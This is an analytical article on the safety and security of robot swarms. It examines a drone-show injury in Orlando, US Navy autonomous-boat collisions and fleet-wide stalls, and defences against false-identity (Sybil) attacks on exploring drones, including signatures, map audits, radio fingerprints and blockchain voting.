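The pilot let the show go on. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the pilot judged that recovering drones from their planned paths in mid-air was more dangerous than letting them finish. The others landed safely, but that is weak support for the decision, because the pilot could not have known how many more drones had wrong paths. One pilot may fly many drones at once only with a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization*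 (2026), which allows Sky Elements to fly up to 1,000 drones until June 2028, now leaves less to the pilot's judgement. It requires the crew to land the show immediately after any collision that does not lead to a normal failsafe response, or once three drones hit the hard geofence. If five drones behave abnormally, the crew must hold the show and land. A mass landing can cause collisions, but over open water these mainly put the operator's equipment at risk.

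The drones' last electronic barrier was the hard geofence, the outer boundary at which a drone's motors stop. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had cut the geofence buffer from 5 m to 1 m, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. A larger buffer lets a stray drone travel farther before its motors stop, so the old value put the fence 4 m closer to the crowd.

The heading error mattered more because it moved the show about 18 m towards the spectators. A 7° turn moves a point 150 m from the pivot by that distance (2 × 150 × sin 3.5°) but barely moves points near the pivot. The fence turned with the show, so if both errors acted in the same direction, it was up to 22 m too close to the crowd. A boundary surveyed on the ground and entered separately from the show's centre and heading would have stayed in place.

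After that, only distance protected the spectators. Video showed one drone speeding towards the audience, but it is unclear from the preliminary report whether this drone hit the boy or whether its motors were running. The published accounts also don't give the boy's distance from the intended fence, so it is unclear whether the missing 22 m would have prevented his injury.

### How far a falling drone travels

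To set a spectator distance, planners calculate how far a drone can move sideways after its motors stop at the hard geofence. Without air resistance, a drone that falls from height *h* reaches the ground in time *t* = √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². It keeps its sideways speed *v* during the fall, so it travels *d* = *v* × *t* sideways before it lands.

A drone that starts falling from 100 m while moving towards the crowd at 8 m/s falls for √(200/9.81) ≈ 4.5 seconds and travels about 36 m horizontally before it lands. Doubling the speed doubles that distance, but doubling the height adds only about 41%.

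Air resistance slows the drone's sideways movement and also its fall, which gives the wind more time to carry it. Suppose that a falling drone cannot exceed 20 m/s, a rough assumption for a machine of this size and weight. The same drone then lands as follows:

| Conditions | Fall time | Sideways distance |
|---|---|---|
| No air resistance | 4.5 s | 36 m |
| Air resistance, no wind | about 6.5 s | about 22 m |
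| Air resistance, 8 m/s wind towards the crowd | about 6.4 s | about 51 m |

The simple formula therefore overestimates the distance in still air and underestimates it in a strong wind. Planners can roughly correct for the wind by adding its speed to the drone's, which gives (8 + 8) × 4.5 ≈ 72 m.

A second *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) from the FAA, for Sky Elements flights near Blue Ridge, Texas, requires this kind of calculation, using the maximum height, the drone's initial speed, the tailwind and a safety factor. The area without spectators must also extend at least 10 m farther for every 30 m of added show height. At a steady fall of 20 m/s, an extra 30 m of height adds 1.5 seconds to the fall. An 8 m/s wind would carry the drone 12 m in that time, so the 10 m minimum would be slightly too small.

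Operators may leave much more room than a fall requires. Intel, in an undated planning sheet for its light shows, gave a sample show area of 190 m by 150 m for 500 drones, or 450 m by 410 m with a 130 m buffer on every side.

The distances in the table do not apply to a drone that flies away under power. At 8 m/s it covers 80 m in ten seconds without losing height, and it may go faster if its controls have failed. The fall calculation assumes that the motors stop at the fence, which requires a roughly correct position estimate, the right boundary in the drone's memory and a working cut-off.

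### What the operator and the regulator did afterwards

The city cancelled the second show that evening, and the FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver. After the preliminary report, the company called the accident an "isolated incident" involving actions outside its established procedures. That explanation seems incomplete because, according to the final report, those procedures had no formal independent check that could have caught the pilot's errors.

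Sky Elements said it had since allowed more time for preparation, expanded pilot training, and begun to require two licensed pilots to confirm independently that the crew has completed the pre-flight steps. More time is a sensible response, since the crew had restarted 500 drones within minutes of a launch. But if both pilots read the centre point from the same screen, they can both accept the same wrong number. A second pilot who measures the launch site, or compares the show's outline with landmarks on a map, is more likely to notice the error.

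FOX 35 Orlando had reported that the suspension would last while the FAA and the NTSB investigated. But in 2025, well before the NTSB finished, the FAA issued a new waiver for shows at the Universal Orlando theme park only, as FOX 35 Orlando's *Universal Orlando drones* reported.

The waiver that runs until 2028 requires a second certified pilot to agree to the final show plan, and both pilots to sign the checklist. Any change to the show that could affect the flight area, the geofence or the direction of flight requires a new checklist. These terms address much of what went wrong in Orlando, though they may not have been written in response to it. The rule for new checklists might not cover a restart of the fleet, because a restart changes no show parameter, even though it is a good time to check the drones' data again.

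For one class of drone, the Blue Ridge waiver also lets Sky Elements replace the second pilot with a "Virtual Co-Pilot process" described in the company's handbook. If the process uses the same centre point and heading as the show software, it will not independently check either.

### Barriers that still work when the data are wrong

The weakness in Orlando was endogenous because it lay in the drones' shared plan and in how the company checked it. It caused derivative harm when a drone injured a child who had no part in the show. No attacker was involved, and the encryption and digital certificates that Shi and colleagues proposed would not have helped, because the wrong centre point came from an authorised pilot on the right laptop.

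A common way to check that all machines have the same plan is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file almost always produces a different code. Each drone sends the hash of its plan to the ground control station, which blocks the launch if any hash differs from the expected one. If the drones in Orlando had reported hashes, the crew could have discovered that the launch file was missing and that two drones had not received the adjustment.

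But matching hashes show only that the drones and the station hold the same data. If the pilot enters a wrong centre point and sends it to every drone, the hashes still match. To find that error, the crew needs a measurement from outside the plan, such as the drones' satellite positions while they stand on the grid. With RTK corrections like those at Docklands, an offset of 5 m would be obvious. To check the heading, the crew could send a test drone to the corner of the flight area nearest the crowd and see whether it hovers over the expected spot.

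Some mistakes will get past these checks, so the public also needs protection that does not use the show's data. If the software places the flight area, the geofence and the calculated landing zone relative to the same centre and heading, one wrong entry moves all three. That error does not move a crowd barrier that the crew positions with a tape measure from a fixed landmark. It also does not affect a separate cut-off unit on each drone with its own satellite receiver and surveyed boundary, although jamming still could.

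Other barriers reduce the injury when a drone reaches someone. For Sky Elements flights over people, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) requires each drone to have a parachute, to have guards or a similar mechanism that keeps the blades from cutting skin, and to weigh no more than 3.5 pounds (1.6 kg). A parachute that slows a falling drone from 20 to 5 m/s reduces its impact energy by a factor of 16. But at 5 m/s the drone takes about 20 seconds to fall 100 m, and an 8 m/s wind can carry it 160 m in that time. Parachutes therefore suit shows that fly over people anyway, but at a lakeside show they could bring drones down among spectators who would otherwise have been out of range.

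Distance is the simplest of these protections, but planners have to allow for errors in the plan itself. If they leave 36 m for a falling drone and the fence is 22 m too close, only 14 m remain. They can guard against this by adding to the distance the largest setup error a crew might plausibly miss, though the audience then has to watch from farther away.

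## The US Navy's drone boat collision: a stopped vessel and a team that did not adapt

Unlike a drone at a light show, which is usually out of the air within seconds of failing, a boat that fails stays on the surface, where other boats can run into it. This happened off California in July 2025, during a US Navy test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, rode over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which published videos of the collision that August, named the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, two American rivals. Neither company nor the Navy would comment.

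According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the moving boat approached at high speed, left the water on a wave just before impact and apparently continued on its course. The stalled boat looked like a Saronic Corsair and the moving one like a BlackSea Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which can run on its own software or under remote control.

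Nobody has said publicly whether the two boats were exchanging positions, so they may not have been a cooperating team. It is also unclear whether software or a person was steering the GARC, and whether its sensors detected the Corsair. But the officials working on the stalled boat knew before the impact that it had stopped. An immediate order for every other boat to stop or keep clear might have prevented the collision.

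### A towed boat starts its engine

A few weeks earlier, on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor, also in California, when the uncrewed boat accelerated past it and capsized it. The captain fell into the water but was not seriously injured. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" that had turned the engine on. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

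A blog post, Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The boat was a GARC with autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris, which was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock. The boat went into autonomous mode, in which it had to stay 80 m from all other objects, and sped away while still tied to the towboat. Its swerving capsized the towboat. It then turned back towards the towboat's captain, and the captain of another support boat steered between them.

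The 80 m rule makes sense at sea but not when the boat is under tow. If the tow line was shorter than 80 m, which is likely in a harbour, the boat could not satisfy the rule however it moved. This would explain why it sped away but not why it turned back, for which the book gives no explanation.

The book treats the June accident as one operator's mistake. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The two accounts of June are compatible, because the operator made a mistake, but the system also let one remote message unlock a boat under tow, and nothing in the software prevented the boat from driving off while attached to another vessel. The source's remark is the only public explanation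 of the July accident.

After the June accident, the Navy paused the activity and added safety procedures. According to the book, the boats also got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. The button is the most convincing of these changes because an operator on the dock cannot press it by mistake.

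### One company's boat, another company's software

BlackSea built the GARCs for the June test, and L3Harris and Anduril, a defence technology company, each supplied software to run them. In 2023 the Pentagon had launched Replicator, a programme to acquire thousands of drones and the software to control them. Under that programme, L3Harris (2024) announced a prototype of AMORPHOUS, software for controlling hundreds or even thousands of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at once. Munoz (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, reported that the company aimed to have a minimum viable version by August 2025. It is not clear that the boat in the June accident was running AMORPHOUS.

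Reuters also reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million after the July collision. The office gave no reason for the pause, so it is weak evidence about what caused the collision. L3Harris said it stood behind its product and that the operator who made the mistake in June did not work for the company.

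Faults can arise between two products that each work as designed. Suppose that the autonomy software sends a speed order every second, and the boat's engine controller has a sensible failsafe that switches to idle if no order arrives for three seconds. If the autonomy software doesn't register the switch, it may keep reporting that the boat is under way, and the other boats will plan their routes as if it were still moving.

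The amount of testing needed also grows quickly as boat types and autonomy systems are added. Two types of boat and two autonomy systems make four combinations, which gives ten possible pairings when two boats meet, including pairings of the same combination. A software company that tests only boats running its own system covers three of the ten.

### When the whole fleet stops

A common-cause failure stopped a whole group of boats in two other Navy tests. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 about a launch of 30 drone boats that May. The boats, which relied on Anduril's Lattice software, rejected their inputs and idled. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up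 report that people could die unless the software configuration was corrected immediately.

Three months later, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to internal Navy documents described in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In tests in April 2025, Starlink had already struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles. The Navy's safety report on those tests also identified problems with radios from one supplier and a network system from another. A trial with one or two boats can miss an overload problem, because it may occur only when the whole team is using the link.

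Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That is reasonable for video and other bulky data, but the messages that keep boats from hitting each other are short, and a slow backup radio could carry them.

### Noticing that a boat has stopped

When one boat stops, the others have to notice, tell each other, steer clear, take over its work and repair any gap in the network. To help them notice, each boat commonly sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the software treats the boat as missing.

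The difficulty is choosing how many. Suppose that 24 boats each send one heartbeat per second to a control station and that 10% get lost at random. The station then expects 86,400 heartbeats an hour. The chance of losing *k* in a row is 0.1 to the power *k*, which gives these approximate results:

| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | False alarms in the team | Distance another boat covers meanwhile at 30 knots |
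|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 per hour | 46 m |
| 5 | 1 per hour | 77 m |
| 8 | 1 in 1,300 hours | 123 m |

Waiting for five missed heartbeats uses up almost all of the 80 m that the L3Harris software required between boats, and waiting for eight uses up more than 80 m. A team can respond in stages instead of choosing one number. After three missed heartbeats, nearby boats give the silent boat more room, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The team reassigns the silent boat's work only after eight.

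Real messages are also lost in bursts, because a wave can block a low antenna for several seconds, so the table understates the number of false alarms at sea. In an outage like the one in August, every heartbeat stops at once, and the software should treat a link failure as more likely than the failure of 24 boats. Each boat then needs a preset action that suits the whole team, such as slowing down and moving to its own waiting area.

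Heartbeats alone might not have helped in July, since a boat with a dead engine can still have a working radio. The message also needs to include the boat's position, measured speed and ordered speed. A boat that is ordered to do 20 knots but makes only one for several seconds probably has a fault. The other boats can check its report with radar or cameras, although a member that sends false data on purpose requires further methods. These sensors are also the last protection against a collision, because they can detect a stopped boat without any message from it.

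### Reconnecting the network and replacing a leader

A boat that stops may also have been relaying messages for others. In a hypothetical team of seven boats, A to G, boats A, B and C all have links to one another, as do E, F and G. D has links to C and E, and relays all messages between the two groups. If D stops, only six of the 15 pairs among the remaining boats can still communicate, three in each group. A spare link between B and F would keep all 15 pairs in contact, and the team could then lose any one boat without splitting.

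The spare link has to be independent of the others. If the links from C to D and from B to F both ran through Starlink, a single outage would cut both. Because the boats move, the software also has to keep checking that a spare link still works, and may have to send a boat to a better relay position.

In the clustered team that Shi and colleagues recommended, the boat that stops may be a group's leader. The simplest way to replace it is to rank the members before the task, so that the highest-ranked boat still in contact takes over. But if the network has split, each part may appoint its own leader, and the leaders may send boats to the same place or leave an area empty. Many computer networks prevent this by requiring a new leader to be accepted by more than half of the original members.

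In the example, four of the seven boats would have to agree. If D was the leader and there is no spare link, each side has only three votes, so neither can appoint a successor and both must fall back on a preset plan. With the spare link, all six remaining boats can vote together. The old leader may recover and start giving orders again, so each new leader gets a higher number than the last, and the boats ignore orders that carry a lower number.

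### Taking over the work

Six boats guarding a ship from all sides each watch a sector of 60°. If one of them stops, its two neighbours can widen their sectors to 90° while the other three stay as they are, or all five can move until each covers 72°. The team could start with the first change because it is quicker, then move to the second to share the load evenly.

The software also has to route the team around the stopped boat, which will drift. At one knot, it moves about 300 m in ten minutes, so a route planned around its last known position may soon lead straight into it.

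A successful trial from 2026 included some of these steps. Paul Lwin, chief executive of the boat maker HavocAI, told Burgess (2026), in *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises*, that six 14-foot Rampage boats had escorted a US Army ship in the Pacific and responded to an approaching vessel "with no humans in the loop". In a video of a similar, earlier demonstration, the nearest boat left the formation to meet the intruder and the others closed the gap.

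If the maker's account is accurate, the software can rearrange a team within a few moments of losing a member. But here the software had sent the boat away, so it had immediate information about which boat was leaving and why. It would not have that information when a boat stalls, and the stalled boat may block the others' path. All six boats also came from one maker, and Lwin did not mention any of them failing.

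### An experiment with failing robots

*Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that deal directly with robots failing during a shared task. Three robots followed three moving targets through an area with hidden danger zones. Some zones disabled a robot's sensors and others cut its communication, either temporarily or for good. The robots still in contact planned their movements together, and any robot cut off from the others planned alone.

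The software balanced accurate tracking against staying away from danger. It recalculated each weight *w* in that balance from the number of robots under attack, *m*, out of a total of *M*:

*w* = *w*(risky) − (*m*/*M*) × (*w*(risky) − *w*(safe))

When no robot was affected, the team used the risky weights and followed the targets closely. When one of the three was affected, every weight moved a third of the way towards its safe value. After each temporary failure, the whole team also behaved very cautiously for ten time steps, or one second in the simulations.

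A robot that had permanently lost its radio could not warn the others, so it stopped tracking and circled the danger zone. Its teammates worked out the zone's centre and size by watching its path.

The main simulations lasted 300 steps, or 30 seconds, and Li and colleagues averaged the sensing results over ten tests. The adaptive team kept tracking, although less accurately after permanent failures than after temporary ones. A team whose software ignored failures lost all its sensors and stopped moving, but it was a weak baseline. Li and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier planner that adapts to failures, aiming to show only that their method was equally capable.

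In their longer run of up to 600 steps with three sensing zones, teams that took more risk failed sooner. The team with the riskiest setting could no longer finish the task after it met the first zone, at around step 100. The team with the middle setting lasted until after step 400, and only the most cautious team got past all three zones.

Li and colleagues repeated the scenarios with three real Crazyflie drones, which are small enough to hold in one hand, following three wheeled robots. They published the flight paths from these tests but no error figures.

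The experiment differs from the case of a stalled boat at sea in several ways. The algorithm receives the type of failure as an input, so the experiment does not test how long a team needs to notice a fault or to tell a brief one from a permanent one. The danger zones stay in place and there are no fixed obstacles. Li and colleagues also left out collisions between robots, because the drones fly at different heights. Boats share one surface, and the July accident was a collision with a stopped boat. The circling signal would not work for a boat without engine power, and at sea it would add another moving obstacle.

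### Trials since the accidents

Neither the Navy nor the builders appear to have announced a fix for the July collision, but both types of boat have moved closer to regular use. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reported the GARC's first live-fire exercise in July 2026. In June, a Navy Corsair helped to rescue two soldiers after a helicopter came down near Oman, according to *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026). The Army said the Philippine exercise also went well, with autonomous boats escorting a supply ship into port from about six miles out.

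Companies have reported progress with mixed teams too. Seapower (2026) reports that Anduril's system passed another maker's sonar detections to Navy operators through the Navy's control system. Sharing detections is easier than sharing control because a late or missing detection doesn't start a boat's engine. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* describes an exercise off Taiwan in which Shield AI's software directed two types of boat built by Thunder Tiger. The companies called the operations resilient, but the article does not give the number of boats or mention a failure among them.

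In October 2026, two companies combined an uncrewed boat with another maker's underwater vehicles and demonstrated them together off California within 48 hours, according to Marine Link's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026). The makers presented this speed as a strength, but it also left very little time to find out what each system does when the other fails.

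Larger vessels are now in sea trials. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare*, a November 2026 opinion piece, describes tests of seven companies' designs, which must cope with waves of up to about eight feet. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* explains that the Navy's new buying scheme makes each developer responsible for delivering a working product. Companies therefore have more reason to make their own vessels reliable than to test how they behave near a competitor's stalled one. The Navy could run that test itself by switching off one vessel without sending an alert to the others, then measuring how long they take to detect the stopped vessel, keep clear of it and cover the gap.

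## False identities in a team of exploring drones

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many team members. A team that accepts every message it receives will treat them all as real.

*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulates false-identity attacks on small drones exploring buildings, tunnels and caves. It also tests a defence that uses only the drones' own sensors and maps, without passwords or keys.

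### How the drones divide a building and merge their maps

Each drone in the simulation builds a map of 20 cm cubic cells and marks each cell as free or occupied. It then looks for frontiers, where explored space borders unknown space, and picks one that is large and near. It broadcasts a claim to that frontier, and for the next 15 seconds the other drones avoid any frontier within 6 m of it. Drones also send map updates to teammates within radio range, so no two need to explore the same room.

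An invented team member can keep real drones away from a frontier by claiming it, and can send map data that makes unexplored rooms look explored or adds walls that do not exist. The team then finishes too early, with no visible sign that anything went wrong. In one simulated office, the drones stopped after 233 seconds with only 72% of the space explored.

The main tests used 40 maps of offices, warehouses, forests and tunnels. Eight drones had ten minutes to explore each map, and an attacker secretly controlled one of them. Without an attack, the team explored 99.8% of the space on average. When the attacker invented eight extra team members that reported random walls, the average fell to 75.1%. The unexplored share was largest in offices (45%) and tunnels (35%), because a few openings there lead to many rooms or branches. It was 12% in warehouses and 8% in forests.

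In three-storey buildings, a more selective attacker used four invented team members to claim the most valuable openings, such as the shafts between floors, and to falsely report walls across them. The team then explored 82.3% of a building on average and 34.6% in the worst case.

The weakness is endogenous because the team accepts identities that nobody has verified. The owner is harmed first, by getting an incomplete map. If the drones were searching for survivors, people in the unmapped rooms could suffer far more, and that harm would be derivative.

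### What encryption and certificates achieve

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but keeping out impostors also requires signatures. Before the mission, the owner gives each drone a secret private key and a certificate that links the drone's name to a matching public key. The drone signs each message with its private key, and its teammates check the signature with the public key. If anyone alters the message on the way, the check fails.

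In two-way authentication, drone A sends drone B a new random number, which B signs and returns with its certificate. The two then swap roles. Because the number changes every time, an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. The survey *Secure communication technologies for UAV swarm* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers may copy a legitimate drone's certificate. The copy alone should not be enough to impersonate the drone, because the attacker also needs its private key to sign the number.

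If the owner issued one certificate per drone, a single compromised drone could not sign messages for eight invented ones. Mahesh and colleagues did not use signatures because they require keys and a trusted authority before the mission. A fire brigade that owns all its drones can meet this requirement fairly easily and should probably use signatures. The requirement is harder to meet when several organisations' drones join during a task. Dai and colleagues also considered conventional certificate systems too demanding for small drones, which have limited processors and batteries. They described lighter schemes, including some that identify a drone by tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits.

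### A captured drone with valid keys

A captured drone still passes all these checks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the capture of an American RQ-170 drone to jamming and false satellite signals, although others dispute the method. An attacker may not need the aircraft. The same survey reports that in 2011 a virus at a US Air Force base recorded pilots' keystrokes during drone missions. A tamper-resistant chip makes it harder to extract a drone's keys, but an attacker who controls the drone's software can still use the chip to sign false messages.

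The owner therefore needs a way to revoke keys. Usually, the owner signs a list of revoked certificates, which drones pass on to one another. Each new list has a higher number, so a drone can recognise the latest one. But a drone that is out of contact keeps its old list and continues to accept the captured member.

If certificates expire quickly, the owner can exclude a captured drone without relying on a revocation message getting through. If each certificate lasts ten minutes, for example, the drone loses access within ten minutes of the owner ceasing to renew its certificate. However, honest drones also reject one another if they lose contact with the owner for longer than that. A sensible compromise is to accept recently expired certificates for the position reports that prevent collisions, but not for commands or map data. Every drone also needs a reliable clock, which it may not have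 if it takes the time from satellite signals that an attacker can fake.

Some teams encrypt all their messages with one shared key. If a drone is captured, the owner has to send a new key to every other member, and a drone that misses the change can't read the team's messages until it receives the new key. Dai and colleagues described a scheme in which neighbouring drones help restore a lost key. The neighbours need an up-to-date revocation list, or they may give the new key to the captured drone.

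None of this begins until somebody notices the capture. Until then, the other drones can judge a member only by its physical traces, data and behaviour.

### Looking for a body behind each identity

Mahesh and colleagues built their defence in five levels, each of which keeps the rules of the levels before it.

The lowest level is an audit of map data. Each cell in a drone's map carries the identity that reported it. When the drone later sees the cell with its own sensors, the software compares the two. Suppose that *c* out of *n* checked cells from one sender were wrong. The software then describes the sender's true error rate, *p*, by the distribution Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *n* − *c*), which is wide after a few checks and narrow after many. It revokes the sender when

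P(*p* > 0.02) > 0.99,

that is, when it is more than 99% certain that over 2% of the sender's data are wrong. Six wrong cells out of 100 are enough, but five are not. After 1,000 checks, an error rate of only 3.1% is enough. The drone then deletes everything the sender reported and asks its neighbours to send their maps again.

The next level adds a presence check. If an identity reports a position in clear view, the drone looks for a body there. It revokes the identity once it is more than 99% certain that the body is missing over half the time. Six failed looks and no successful ones are enough, since 1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.992. The simulated camera detects a real drone 90% of the time, so it would very rarely miss one six times in a row.

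This level also lets a drone vouch for an identity after checking at least 2,000 of its map cells and finding no more than 1% wrong. Data from that identity can then support data from others. This probably helped patient attackers, whose invented identities could earn trust by passing on real map data and avoiding every camera. The third level prevents this by letting a drone vouch only for an identity whose body it has seen. It also checks walls separately, because thousands of correct empty cells can keep the overall error rate low even when a few walls are false.

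The fourth level is a quarantine. A drone stores data from an unconfirmed identity but does not use them, and it ignores claims to frontiers made under that identity. The drone confirms an identity when it sees the corresponding body, or when two other drones whose bodies it has seen report seeing that body.

An invented member can still pass as real if it claims to be 30 cm from a real drone, because the camera detects a drone there. The fifth level therefore assigns each physical drone only to the identity whose reported position is closest. Any other identity that claims the same drone counts as absent and soon loses its place in the team.

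### How well the defence worked

The audit alone restored exploration to between 99.4% and 99.8%. False data was harder to remove. Careful attackers still left 3,000 to 4,800 false cells in each honest drone's map, compared with about 60 without an attack. Such cells could block a route that a rescuer needs. The quarantine removed most of them, except when the invented members stayed beside real drones.

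| Defence, with four invented members | Careful attacker: space explored, false cells | Attacker beside real drones: space explored, false cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3%, 18,726 | 95.7%, 17,098 |
| Quarantine | 99.7%, 61 | 99.8%, 782 |
| Quarantine and binding | 99.7%, 60 | 99.8%, 57 |

Binding also helped in three narrow caves and in teams of 16, where the quarantine had probably confirmed some invented members because real drones were nearby. The extra checking slowed exploration. Without an attack, a team explored 90% of a map in 134 seconds with no defence and in 155 seconds with the quarantine.

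Two compromised drones working together, each with four invented members, left 1,386 false cells per map despite the quarantine. Most likely each confirmed the other's inventions, which satisfied the rule of two witnesses. Mahesh and colleagues did not test binding against such a pair.

In 2,350 missions, a drone revoked an honest teammate only twice, once after finding four mismatches among just 45 wall cells. In both cases the other 13 honest teammates continued to accept that drone's data, because each drone decides for itself which teammates to revoke.

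Most of these simulations treated a drone as a moving point with limited acceleration. A repeat of 60 missions tested this simplification with a model of a 27 g Crazyflie, whose motors respond with a delay and whose camera tilts with its body. The quarantine and binding worked as well as before, with at least 99.7% of the space explored and 60 to 65 false cells per map. But eight drones crashed after overshooting by 6 to 8 cm in narrow passages, while none had crashed in the simpler model. Five of the crashes happened without any attack. The drones crashed because their safety guard was designed as if they could stop instantly.

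The simulation also gave the drones their exact positions at all times. Real drones indoors have to estimate their positions, and the errors grow over time. The audit tolerates a mismatch of two cells, so an error of more than 40 cm could make maps from honest drones contradict each other. Smoke or darkness would make it harder to see a teammate's body. Delay also affects binding, because a drone flying at 1.5 m/s is 30 cm from its last reported position after 0.2 seconds. The tests do not cover a compromised drone that sends false maps under its own identity.

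### Comparing the directions of radio signals

A real member also has its own radio transmitter. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses this to detect identities that share a transmitter.

A signal reaches the receiver directly and by reflection from walls and objects. Its strength from each direction forms a pattern of peaks that depends on where the transmitter is. Measuring this pattern normally takes an array of antennas too bulky for a small drone. Each drone in this experiment carried two antennas and turned on the spot, and the software combined the readings as if they came from a large array. An attacker can't disguise the pattern by changing the transmitter's power, because that changes both antennas' readings by the same factor and the software uses their ratio.

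The software then gives each identity *i* a confidence score:

*α*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ × ∏ (1 − *γ*ᵢⱼ), multiplied over every other identity *j*

Here *β*ᵢ measures how well the signal's direction fits the identity's reported position, and *γ*ᵢⱼ measures how closely the signal's pattern matches that of identity *j*. If *β* is 0.95 and *γ* is 0.02 for each of nine other identities, the score is about 0.79. If *γ* is 0.97 for just one of them, the score cannot exceed 0.03. The attacker's real identity also gets a low score because its signal has the same pattern as the invented ones.

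Gil and colleagues used ground robots as the transmitters in an 8 m by 10 m room and classed every identity scoring below 0.5 as false. They detected 96.3% of the false identities from a stationary or moving attacker, and all of those from an attacker that varied its power. They also misclassified between 3.0% and 6.1% of honest robots. If these errors are independent, a group of ten honest robots has a 26% to 47% chance of losing at least one member. Using the score as a weight is safer where the task allows it. When drones had to position themselves near the robots they served, false identities drew them an average of 3.77 m from their ideal places, but weighting reduced this to 2 cm.

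The method works best indoors. In a chamber without echoes, the drone could not tell an honest robot from an attacker in exactly the same direction, but it could when they were 3° apart. Reflections solved this problem in an ordinary room, but drones in open sky will receive fewer reflections. For robots with a single antenna, *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) proposes small tags that reflect incoming signals one after another to create distinguishable patterns.

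*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that radio checks can offer only probable protection because of noise. With digital signatures, by contrast, all copies of one member carry the same signature, so the software can treat them as one. Gil and colleagues also assumed that each attacker had one antenna and that the drones doing the checking were honest. A captured drone that uses only its own identity would pass the radio check, because its signal matches no other drone's.

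### Voting members out through a blockchain

Some researchers want swarms that robots from different owners can join during a task. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such a swarm govern its own membership. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions by voting under rules written into shared software. The robots vote on which members to remove, not on whether to admit newcomers, and a separate limit controls how fast newcomers arrive.

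Each robot stores a copy of the blockchain, a record divided into blocks. Every block contains a code calculated from the previous block, so changing an old block breaks the link to all later ones. The original members take turns adding blocks, ideally every 15 seconds.

In the experiments, robots estimated what share of a floor was white, and malicious robots reported values that were too low. About every eight minutes, each robot checked the others' recent estimates for suspicious patterns. A vote began if at least half of the eligible robots, and no fewer than five, asked for one. Each then submitted a list of suspects. After five more blocks, the software removed every robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes against it. A newcomer could vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten.

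The longer wait worked much better. In the hardest simulations, every newcomer was malicious and two more arrived after each removal. Malicious robots peaked at 80% of the swarm with the longer wait and 100% with the shorter one. After arrivals stopped, their share fell below a third with the longer wait but stayed high with the shorter one. One run with real robots at each setting showed a broadly similar fall in numbers.

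Zakir and colleagues wrote that the limit on newcomers prevents Sybil attacks, but the experimenters controlled who entered, and the voting rules don't check that each new identity belongs to a separate machine. An invented member can also send plausible estimates until it gains a vote, so the wait may only delay a patient attacker.

Blockchain votes are also slow. Five blocks take at least 75 seconds, and often longer when robots are out of range of one another. Even then, some robots may have an outdated copy of the blockchain. *Analysis and Mitigation of Inconsistencies in Blockchain-Enabled Robot Swarms* (Simionato, Strobel and colleagues, 2025) simulated swarms whose robots could communicate only within 10 cm. A swarm of eight had to wait around 100 seconds for about an 80% chance of acting on consistent information, and a swarm of 24 had to wait around 120. The exploring drones described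 earlier covered 90% of a map in 134 seconds, so most of their work would be over before such a vote took effect. The method better suits slow tasks such as monitoring pollution.

When the network splits, each part continues with its own copy of the blockchain. A robot that has added a block must wait while about half of the others add theirs, so a part with too few of the original members soon stops. If 12 robots split into groups of nine and three, the larger group can continue, but the smaller one can add at most three blocks, too few to complete a vote. If they split evenly, each half can add up to six blocks before it stops, and in principle each could vote to remove a different robot. When the halves meet again, the software keeps one version of the blockchain and discards the other.

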